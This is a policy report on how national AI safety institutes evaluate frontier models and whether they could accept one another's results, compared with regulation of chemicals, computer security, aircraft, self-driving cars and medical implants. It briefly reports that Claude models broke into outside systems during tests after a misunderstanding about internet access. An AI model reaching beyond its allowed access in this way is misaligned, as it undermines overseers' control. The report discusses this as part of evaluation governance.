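6. **Number of attempts.** If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at a task, an institute that reports the average gives it 30%. An institute that allows ten attempts and needs only one success would pass it about 97% of the time. Luck matters too. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had completed its simulated attack in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and later gave a figure of three in ten.
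7. **Grading.** The institutes may use different graders. In the third exercise, one AI grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%.

Faulty tasks can also lower a score. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle referred agents to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The joint report itself contains an error, because its detailed analysis and its summary identify different models as the one sensitive to temperature.

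An institute that receives a score from another country therefore needs the test settings and, ideally, the full record of the model's answers. Without them, it cannot tell an error like Singapore's from a deliberate choice like the American team's.

### What the members have agreed

On 12 February 2026, a date given in MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026), the network published eight points of agreement. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should:

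- decide what a test is for before running it
- describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test
- match the settings to the purpose
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading the model's answers
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are and make tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures.

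The members left five questions open: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what to test when money is short, how flexible report templates should be, how to test a complete product instead of the model alone, and what information evaluators should share. The last question matters most when an institute relies on foreign results. A full description lets another institute check a test of biological or cyber abilities, but it may also help someone misuse the model.

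More detailed guidance followed in July, when the members met in Seoul. It tells evaluators to mark every model by the same criteria but lets them adapt their prompts to each model when they want to measure its best performance. They should refine those prompts on some questions and calculate the final score on others they have not yet looked at. They should also try a small sample first, compare AI graders with human ones, and record the model version, host and settings. A team that followed this advice would probably have noticed a fault like Singapore's before publishing.

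The guidance covers only automatically graded tests, mostly question-and-answer ones. It leaves out red-teaming, agents, uplift trials and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it fully and still disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to release.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how three members took up the open questions separately. Singapore wrote about testing complete products. France advised institutes with few resources to start from the decision that a test is meant to inform. Canada argued for as much openness as possible while withholding dangerous material, such as question sets on biological weapons. The network plans to work on agents next.

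Neither the February statement nor the July guidance commits a member to accept another's results, and no member appears to have promised this elsewhere. The documents make it easier for members to rely on each other's results, but they fall well short of the mutual recognition that countries have for some chemical tests.

### Agreements between two countries

On 1 April 2024, the American and British governments signed an agreement on AI testing that provided for at least one joint test of a publicly available model and possible staff exchanges. Later that year, the two countries' institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The agreement gave Britain no right of access to American models, so it could not prevent the White House from requesting in September 2026 that new models be withheld from Britain's AISI.

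Britain and Canada renewed their own partnership on 13 October 2026, two days after newspapers reported the end of that request. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises regular exchanges on new models' abilities and on testing methods. The two governments can share sensitive findings through Five Eyes intelligence channels, which may solve part of the secrecy problem. The wording on joint work is weaker, because they are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

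The partnership also aims for compatible standards that would allow "recognition" of good security practices. This aim is the closest either agreement comes to mutual recognition, but it concerns how organisations protect their AI systems and does not oblige AISI to accept a Canadian test result, or the reverse.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI needs no agreement with Beijing to test Chinese models whose weights are public. Its first major evaluation, in 2025, found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). CAISI has since tested other Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST.

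The April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows that a model's results can depend heavily on who chooses the test questions. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI ran the weights on rented computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was working properly.

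On that public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90%, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, it scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5, possibly because the public questions were in its training data. DeepSeek might also have reported the tests on which it did best. CAISI says it chose its own tests before seeing the results.

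CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, so readers have reason to want an independent check. Because the weights are public, outsiders can repeat some of the tests, but not the unpublished programming test that contributed to the gap. CAISI also reported a result favourable to DeepSeek, which is some reassurance. The model was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

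AISI has partly checked CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was similar to GPT-5 across five subjects. It tested the model on 70 narrow cyber tasks and reached a close result, placing it between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, according to Import AI's *Open vs closed gaps; Kimi K3; Demis’ big policy plan* (2026). AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, a smaller gap than CAISI's eight months, but its estimate covers only cyber abilities and includes the stronger GLM-5.2.

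In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Moonshot AI had released the model on 16 July, with the weights due by 27 July. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of writing code to exploit software flaws, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). It completed AISI's simulated network attack once in ten attempts (TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*).

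Moonshot later published Kimi K3's weights, so other countries can check its results in this comparison. To repeat the tests on the American models, they would need the developers' cooperation, because the institutes tested those models with safeguards switched off and the public versions keep them on.

These results also go out of date quickly. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 had been released in June, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public since November.

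### China's own tests before release

China's interim measures, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else.

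The listed risks include discrimination and violations of privacy, but the first group concerns political content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. CAISI (2025) also tests political content, but it measures how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's talking points and treats a high score as a sign of censorship. An answer that helps a model pass in China could therefore count against it in the United States. Better testing methods would not remove this disagreement, because the two governments want different answers.

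### Dividing the work or repeating it

Ten institutes could test more subjects if each specialized in one and relied on the others for the rest. Specialists are scarce, and a developer about to release a model has little time to help ten teams run the same test. Some members are also better suited to certain work. In the first exercise the American institute tested Llama in fourteen languages but wrote all its worked examples in English, and the members concluded that native speakers could have improved the test.

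Dividing the work can leave some members unable to test models alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in each of the three exercises, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated material and marked answers in Kiswahili, but Singapore ran the tasks. The paper found no record that Kenya or Canada had run a model in any exercise.

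Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, which may omit some of the smaller partners' work, and either country may have chosen its role. Canada's position suggests that national wealth is not the whole explanation. But a country that only supplies questions and marks answers cannot easily repeat a test when it doubts the result. In the third exercise, the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best able to notice this had the least control over how the grading worked.

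Singapore's maths score is the best argument for repeating tests. If Singapore had been the only institute to test Llama, it might have published 89.9%, and a government relying on that figure would have had no reason to suspect an error. Repetition also protects a country whose partner stops sharing. If Britain had left all cyber testing to CAISI, it would have had no results of its own when American policy changed in September.

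A second test is less valuable if it copies the first too closely. If ten institutes had run the puzzle with the misnamed file, all of them would have underestimated the model. Repeating a test in full is also wasteful when the first result is sound, as the American maths score was.

Instead, one institute could run the whole test and another could rerun a sample of it with its own software and graders. In 200 maths questions, a fault like Singapore's would have produced about 13 extra wrong answers, enough to prompt someone to read the transcripts. Results from agent tests vary more between attempts, so those tests would need larger samples. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead part of the work. This would let smaller institutes do these checks too, though developers of closed models would have to agree.

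## Foreign test results in chemicals, computer security and aircraft

Chemical regulators rarely repeat any part of a foreign safety test. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, agreed in 1981 to accept one another's laboratory data on chemicals. Many governments also accept foreign security certificates for computer products, and aviation regulators rely heavily on the work of the regulator in an aircraft manufacturer's home country. That reliance failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people.

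### Chemicals: shared data and separate decisions

The OECD says its Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system requires each participating country to accept safety data from any other if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice.

The guidelines set out about 150 test methods, according to Concawe, the European oil refiners' environmental research association. The principles of good laboratory practice cover management and record-keeping. Such rules go back to the 1970s, when American inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest private testing laboratories, had falsified animal studies.

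Suppose a pesticide company hires a laboratory in India, which takes part in the system although it is not an OECD member:

1. The laboratory follows the guideline for a 90-day feeding study in rats. It tests at least three doses and a control group, with at least ten males and ten females in each group.
2. One named scientist takes responsibility for the study. Staff who do not work on it check the procedures, and the laboratory archives the raw data so that someone else can reconstruct what happened.
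3. Indian government inspectors visit the laboratory and can audit individual studies. Inspectors from other participating countries periodically evaluate the Indian inspection programme.
4. The company sends the results to regulators in Germany and the United States. Neither may demand a repeat just because the work took place in India.
5. Each regulator decides for itself how much of the pesticide people can safely eat.

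The regulators can reach different answers in the last step. Regulators commonly divide the highest harmless dose by 100, because people may be more sensitive than rats and some people are more sensitive than others. If that dose was 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit would be 0.1 milligrams. American pesticide law normally adds another factor of ten to protect children, which would lower the limit to 0.01 milligrams. The two countries would then have set limits ten times apart from the same data. The 1981 decision, which Concawe quotes, requires countries to accept data "for purposes of assessment" and other protective uses, but does not require them to accept another country's conclusion.

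All 38 OECD members and seven other countries take part in MAD, according to the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety*, which credits it with saving around €309 million a year. That estimate covers more than MAD. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) gives it as the total for the organisation's work on chemicals. APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* says it includes the benefits of common report formats and of computer methods that predict toxicity without a laboratory test.

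APEC reports savings of €317.9 million and costs of €8.8 million, for a net saving of €309.1 million. Companies also need 32,702 fewer animals a year to test new industrial chemicals. The estimate is not precise, because the OECD collected the data from governments and from the industries that benefit, but the savings would exceed the costs even if the true savings were a tenth of the estimate.

### Computer security: certificates with a limited reach

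The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A manufacturer states what its product protects against, and a licensed laboratory checks whether it does. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates, and so accept a conclusion about the product, whereas members of MAD accept only the data. The arrangement had 33 participants in December 2024, after Jordan and Belgium had joined, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Both joined as "certificate consuming" members, which accept certificates but do not issue any under the arrangement.

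Traditional certificates carry an evaluation assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, evaluators mainly check that the product works as its documentation describes. At EAL4 they also study its design and some of its source code, and at EAL7 they check a mathematical proof about the design. A higher level means that the evaluators looked more closely, not necessarily that the product is more secure.

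The original arrangement of 2000 covered certificates up to EAL4. The 2014 revision covers most products only up to EAL2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. The revision also covers evaluations of how a manufacturer repairs flaws, and certificates based strictly on a "collaborative protection profile". Such a profile is a detailed list of security requirements for one type of product, which governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together.

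Members narrowed the arrangement because they wanted results that different laboratories could reproduce at a reasonable cost. An EAL4 evaluation relies heavily on the evaluators' judgement, so two laboratories might award the same level after rather different work. A shared profile leaves less to their judgement. But under the narrower arrangement, a manufacturer could no longer count on worldwide recognition of a deeper examination.

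European countries kept a separate agreement that recognises higher levels, including EAL7 for smart cards. This smaller group had laboratories with long experience of such products, and its members were willing to trust the laboratories' results at those levels.

The original arrangement, whose text is still on the Common Criteria website, also makes an exception for national security. A member may reject a certificate if it is considering the product for protecting classified information, but only for that use. A ministry could therefore accept a foreign certificate for the firewall in front of its public website and reject the same certificate for its secret network.

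### How regulators came to rely on the 737 MAX's American approval

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the first version of the 737 MAX in March 2017. Other countries' regulators did not repeat all of the FAA's work. Under bilateral agreements, a regulator normally "validates" a foreign approval, a form of reliance in which it examines new or unusual features itself and accepts the home regulator's findings on the rest.

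After the crashes, the FAA asked a panel of 28 specialists and an independent chairman to review how it had approved the aircraft's flight controls. The members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Their findings are in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

The panel concentrated on MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds, where it could act much more aggressively. Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments to reflect the change, and the documents it gave the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as one complete function. During certification, a description of MCAS was dropped from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA officials judging pilot training did not fully understand MCAS.

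FAA (2021) lists two of the resulting faults. MCAS depended on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the software could repeatedly reset itself and push the nose down.

The FAA had delegated a high percentage of its approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The panel accepted that this is common practice around the world and does not in itself make aircraft unsafe. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and the panel heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made these approvals.

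Foreign regulators were thus relying on the FAA, which was itself relying on the manufacturer. Validation focuses on whatever looks new, and the FAA could hardly alert them to a change its own specialists had not understood. The panel's report does not cover what each foreign regulator knew, so this explanation is partly an inference.

The age of the design made the problem worse. Boeing had certified the first 737 in 1967, and American rules let it concentrate on the parts that had changed and the areas those changes affected. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed these rules, but that the rules did not adequately cover interactions among many small changes.

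### The grounding and the separate reviews

The second crash happened in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft the next day, and Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. The FAA said that day that it still had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, a few hours after Canada did.

Foreign regulators had each kept the power to close their own airspace, and they used it while the evidence was still incomplete. They did not first have to prove that the FAA's approval was wrong.

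They were also less willing to follow the FAA in letting the aircraft fly again. The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once in each event. Brazil followed a week later. Canada and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which had insisted on their own reviews, including test flights, waited until January 2021, as did Britain. China did not approve the changes until December 2021, and its airlines resumed regular passenger flights only in 2023.

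The extra reviews led to some different requirements. Canada and EASA let pilots silence a false stall warning by a method the FAA had not approved. EASA also temporarily banned the aircraft from certain high-precision landing approaches. But the American, Canadian, Brazilian and European agencies evaluated pilot training together.

AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the panel's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among regulators. Because of the loss of trust, several agencies had to find specialists for work they would once have left largely to the Americans.

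### Stable test methods

The OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system for chemicals works partly because laboratories can use the same test method for years. AI institutes have no such lasting method for testing most dangerous abilities. Their shared guidance of July 2026 covers only automatically graded tests, and competent teams can still get different scores from the same model because they use different prompts, tools and software.

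Publishing the questions in an AI test can also inflate a model's score, because they can end up in its training data. Chemical tests do not have this problem, since a rat reacts to a pesticide in the same way whether or not the test guideline is public. Institutes could publish the procedure and keep the questions secret, but a foreign government would then need another way to check the quality of the questions.

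The Common Criteria precedent suggests that institutes should start by accepting foreign results from the tests that require the least judgement. An institute could more easily accept a foreign score on a set of hacking puzzles than a foreign red-teamer's opinion that a model's safeguards are strong. But the score may be a weaker measure of real danger.

Testing rules can stay fixed for too long. The panel on the 737 MAX found that some FAA rules and guidance were out of date, including assumptions about how quickly pilots recognise and react to a failure. AI abilities change much faster than aircraft, so an agreement would need a quick way to replace old tests. Countries would also need to state which version of the test they used, or they could mistake a better result on an easier test for evidence of a safer model.

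### Testers who accept inspection

Government inspectors oversee chemical laboratories. Common Criteria certification bodies are periodically assessed by other members. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) mentions a similar system at the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical products. Its testing bodies review one another, and in return countries are not allowed to demand duplicate tests.

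Nobody inspects AISI or CAISI in this way. Their joint exercises have some of the same value, because a team that gets an unusual score has to explain it, as Singapore's team did with school maths problems. But the institutes know they are taking part in an exercise, so the results may not reflect how carefully they work when a developer wants an answer in two weeks.

Private evaluators need inspection even more, because the developers they test are often their clients. UK AISI says the institutes' guidance should support third-party evaluators, but nobody checks whether those evaluators follow it. The European Commission plans to set criteria for them by 2027, which could be a first step toward inspecting them.

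An inspector of AI testers could check records of the model version, the settings and every attempt, including those left out of the final score. The inspector should also check whether the test environment is secure. An inspection might have caught the misunderstanding about internet access that helped Claude models break into outside systems during tests.

Classified testing would be harder to inspect, since a foreign inspector would need clearance. The Common Criteria lets members refuse a certificate for secret uses, but a similar rule would not help much here, because if the only test that covers nuclear weapons is secret, other countries have no public result to accept.

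### A product that does not change after testing

A chemical keeps the same structure from batch to batch, although impurities can vary. Secure software changes because manufacturers have to repair newly discovered flaws. A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version, so after a repair customers may have to choose between the certified version and a safer one that isn't certified.

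The same problem is greater for AI models. A developer can retrain a model, adjust its safeguards, give it new tools or change its standing instructions without changing its name. An institute can identify the weights with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Any change to the weights would change the code. The fingerprint does not cover safeguards or tools that are separate from the weights, so a report would have to record those too.

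Open-weight models are the easiest case because two countries can download the same file, compare fingerprints and run the same test. But neither result applies to versions that users later modify.

Retesting after every small update would be impractical, so an agreement needs a rule about which changes require a new test. The EU's Code of Practice has an exemption for models about as safe as one already tested, which resembles the rule that let Boeing build on an old approval. The 737 MAX panel recommended evaluating each change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including the crew. For AI, this would mean retesting a model with its actual tools and safeguards when, for example, a developer gives it control of a computer, even if its weights have not changed.

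### A right to refuse

Each older system leaves countries some freedom to disagree. Chemical regulators can draw their own conclusions, Common Criteria members can reject certificates for secret uses, and aviation authorities can ground a foreign aircraft.

A similar right would be easy to write into an AI agreement but might be hard to limit. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exclusions for defence and national security recur across the AI laws it studied. Tests for cyber attacks and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons concern national security. If countries could refuse any result on that ground, the agreement might cover little that governments worry about. The Common Criteria's exception is narrower because it depends on how a member plans to use the product.

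A body that refuses to accept foreign test results also needs the power to act on its refusal. EASA could ground the 737 MAX in Europe, and the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model that breaks the AI Act, but AISI has no such power in Britain.

A country that refuses a foreign result will usually want to run its own test. Aviation regulators could do this because Boeing needed their approval and so cooperated. An AI institute that has no legal right of access, or whose access a foreign government can block, may be able to reject a foreign result but not run its own test.

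### An AI agreement modelled on chemical data

MAD is a better model for AI than a system of shared certificates. Under MAD, AISI would have to accept CAISI's records as evidence, but the two countries would not have to agree on an acceptable level of risk. Britain's lack of an approval for AI models would also matter less.

Countries could probably adopt such a commitment soon only for automatically graded tests of open-weight models. The method is fairly settled, both countries can identify the model, and either can repeat the test if it doubts the result. The countries would still have to arrange inspections. Expert red-teaming of a closed model on an American server meets none of these conditions well.

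*Looking ahead* (2025), a paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, proposed a more ambitious arrangement between the EU's AI Office and AISI. The two bodies would align how they measure risks and set thresholds, working towards "mutual risk measurement recognition", but would handle the most sensitive information separately. Shared thresholds would go further than MAD, under which each country decides what is safe. Article 39 of the AI Act allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems under an agreement, but does not provide for this.

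### The proposal to certify countries

Trager and colleagues propose that countries accept one another's oversight of AI instead of individual test results. A new International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each country had adopted and could enforce them. National regulators would supervise the companies. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

The system would work as follows:

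1. The organisation and national regulators agree on standards for AI companies, models and data centres.
2. A country writes the standards into its law. In the version that the paper sketches, it licenses the companies and large data centres involved and requires an evaluation of each advanced model by the developer or a third party.
3. The organisation audits the country and certifies it if its rules and its enforcement are good enough. A country without its own specialists can ask the organisation to monitor companies on its behalf.
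4. Certified countries refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
5. To keep its certificate, a country may have to apply these trade restrictions itself.

A common weakness of international agreements is that each member would rather leave it to others to punish violators. The fifth step addresses this because a country that declined to enforce the restrictions would risk losing its own access to the market.

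Aviation and shipping are the model for this. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' safety oversight, and other countries can then ban airlines from places that fall short. Trager and colleagues report that worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. The Financial Action Task Force does similar work on money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022.

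These figures support the proposal only modestly. Better engines, navigation and training also made flying safer, and the paper concedes that it is hard to tell whether the task force has reduced money laundering. The comparison does show that countries will submit to outside audits when they would otherwise risk losing trade.

### Objections to certifying countries

Trager and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties. The most powerful countries share an interest in safe aircraft and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but they compete over AI. Some might use the organisation to learn what rival companies can do, as states apparently used the International Atomic Energy Agency to discover technological secrets. AI standards may also reveal how the best models work.

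The proposal reduces this risk by leaving inspections of companies to their home governments. The organisation might then know too little to set good standards. A country could try to remedy this by recommending a standard without explaining the secret technical reason for it, but other countries may not be persuaded.

Trade restrictions are also harder to apply to software than to ships. A port can turn away a ship, but customs officers cannot tell by looking at a car whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. The threat of restrictions would be strongest against companies that sell AI services openly and weakest against criminals or people who download a model. The system could also collapse if a large market left. Trager and colleagues warn that one important departure could lead to others, at least where enforcement is a condition of membership.

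In 2017, the United States had one of the most experienced aviation regulators in the world, and it would almost certainly have passed an audit of its oversight. But its staff approved the 737 MAX without understanding one piece of its software. Certifying a country's regulator would make such a mistake less likely, but other governments would still need to be able to examine a particular model.

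Trager and colleagues also consider a club of friendly countries, which could start sooner and share more secrets but would have less legitimacy elsewhere. The European agreement on higher security levels is a small example of how such a club can work alongside a wider agreement. But an AI club without the United States and China would leave out the developers of most of the strongest models.

### Newer proposals

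At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a forum that would establish "globally accepted standards for testing", according to PYMNTS. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that the United States might lead it. SiliconANGLE (2026) identifies enforcement as the unsolved problem, because inspectors can examine an aircraft but can see little of what happens inside a data centre. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposes including governments and civil society in writing the standards and making the results enforceable.

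Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, suggested an American-led standards body in July. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, explains that he would model it on the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal agency's oversight. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Other countries might be able to use such a body's results, but they would be relying on a tester funded by industry, and the 737 MAX shows the risk of regulators relying too heavily on the companies they supervise.

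A proposal from September is closer to that of Trager and colleagues. The leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, signed a statement whose full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the signatories want mandatory pre-release testing by qualified outside experts. They also asked United Nations members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The statement does not specify whether this body would check countries, companies or both. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

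Britain, France and Japan did join a narrower commitment on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. They promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository. This could give institutes more of the detail they need to check foreign results. But the declaration does not oblige anyone to accept those results, and it does not set up any inspection of testers.

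OpenAI and Anthropic signed the declaration, but the American government did not. The declaration therefore does not commit CAISI to publishing in the common format, even when it tests those companies' models.

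## Forum shopping in self-driving cars, medical implants and AI

Forum shopping means choosing the jurisdiction or tester most likely to give the answer one wants. When governments accept one another's test results, a developer needs only one lenient tester to reach all their markets. A company can shop for permission to run a test, as Uber did with its self-driving cars, or for a favourable verdict, as journalists posing as a manufacturer did with a hip implant.

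### Uber's move from California to Arizona

In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The company argued that the rule covered only cars that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed, and on 21 December it revoked the registration of 16 cars.

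The next day, Uber sent the cars to Arizona by truck. Arizona required no testing permit and registered self-driving cars like any other vehicle (Etehad, 2016, *Uber moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*). Governor Doug Ducey welcomed Uber with "open arms and wide open roads".

California's permit was not hard to get. The department said it could issue one less than 72 hours after receiving a completed application, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016), and 20 companies were already following the state's rules. But permit holders had continuing duties, such as reporting how often the automated system disengaged.

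Uber had other links with Arizona, including a research partnership with the University of Arizona on optics for mapping and safety (Fortune, 2016). But the cars left a day after California revoked their registration, so the permit dispute almost certainly caused the move.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

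The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it not to make an emergency stop if braking could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it, and had disabled Volvo's own automatic braking during tests. The company relied on the operator to intervene, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact.

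The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona transport department's "insufficient oversight" of testing.

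Uber had planned to put two people in each car in San Francisco, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock* (2016). The car in Tempe had only one, and the NTSB found that removing the second operator had made the tests riskier.

California's rules might not have prevented the crash. The NTSB says they required trained operators, active monitoring and earlier tests in controlled conditions, but not a second operator. The board also noted that no comprehensive study had measured how well state rules worked. The effect of differing state laws on where Uber tested is well documented, but it is only an inference that stricter law would have saved the woman's life.

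Ducey had Uber's tests suspended eight days after the crash. When the NTSB published its report in November 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona just as Uber had.

### A fictitious hip implant

In the European Union, notified bodies certify the riskier medical devices. They are mostly private firms that member states license and supervise, and the European Commission (2012) counted about 80 of them. The manufacturer hires and pays the notified body, as *From embodiment to evidence* explains in its account of failed metal hips. Once certified, a device can be sold throughout the EU and in several neighbouring countries.

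In 2012, reporters from the BMJ, a British medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph invented an all-metal hip implant. They modelled it on a real one that its manufacturer had recalled, and wrote in its file that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. They then approached 14 notified bodies in five countries. Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012) reports the responses:

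- Prices ranged from €2,750 to €50,000, and the bodies competed on cost, speed and their promised rates of approval.
- An official at ITC, a Czech body, said it was on the side of manufacturers and not of patients.
- EVPU, a Slovak body, was willing to "cross the line" and advise the applicant, despite a ban on direct consultation.
- A Hungarian body said its clients rarely failed, if ever.

Only four of the 14 raised concerns about the implant, by Mesh Medical Device News Desk's account.

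Reports differ on how close the implant came to approval. *Undercover action*, by the BMJ's editor, Godlee (2012), says the reporters submitted the full file to one body. That body accepted the design and said it would approve the implant after seeing manufacturing documents and visiting the factory. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* (2013) describes provisional approvals in both Slovakia and the Czech Republic. Neither report mentions a final certificate, and the reporters could hardly have obtained one because they had no factory.

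According to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*, ITC said it had complied with the law, and SGS, whose Budapest office featured in the Telegraph's story, said its technical review would have caught the problem. A Hungarian government inquiry found that the country's notified bodies had not issued a certificate, a contract or even an offer, according to the Ministry of Human Resources' *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*.

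These replies weaken the case against particular firms, especially those in Hungary. The sting is still good evidence that a manufacturer could look for an easy examiner, though it cannot show how many real manufacturers did. UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012) reports that a committee of MPs was shocked by "forum shopping" for the least stringent regimes.

### Reform of the notified bodies

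European reform had begun before the sting. The notified bodies' trade association notes in *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015) that the Commission's draft rules date from September 2012, a month before the story appeared. Much of the criticism had been prompted by an earlier scandal, in which a French company filled breast implants with what was apparently industrial silicone, contrary to its notified body's approval.

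The sting added to the pressure, and Kyhlstedt (2022), in *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe*, credits it with leading the British health secretary to promise action and with closer scrutiny that reduced the number of notified bodies from 75 to 58. A 2013 regulation also introduced joint assessments of firms that wanted to become notified bodies, according to Obelis' *More Supervision on Notified Bodies by NEW 920/2013 Regulation*. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then set stricter requirements, and by February 2020 only 11 bodies had qualified under it.

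Manufacturers can still choose their notified body, but Article 53, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, forbids them to apply to two at once for the same assessment. If a manufacturer withdraws its application before the body decides, the body must inform all the others, so the manufacturer can no longer leave a strict examiner without the others knowing. The British committee had wanted to go further, with a public record of every approach to any notified body.

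### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose an unsafe product has a 20% chance of passing any one test, and its developer may try five independent testers. The chance of failing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance of passing at least one is about 67%. A developer that may show only the pass has more than tripled its chances without making the product safer. At the lowest price the reporters were quoted, five attempts would cost €13,750.

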